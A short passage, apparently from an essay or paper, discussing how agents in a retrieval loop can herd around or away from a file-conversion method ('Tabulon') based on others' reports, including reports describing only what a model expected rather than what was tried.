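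If a safe method of converting Tabulon files failed for its first two users by bad luck, agents that read their complaints might avoid it in the same way. The simulation assumes, however, that people report what happened when they tried an option. In a retrieval loop, some pages describe only what a model expected to happen, so even a method that many agents recommend may never have been tried.
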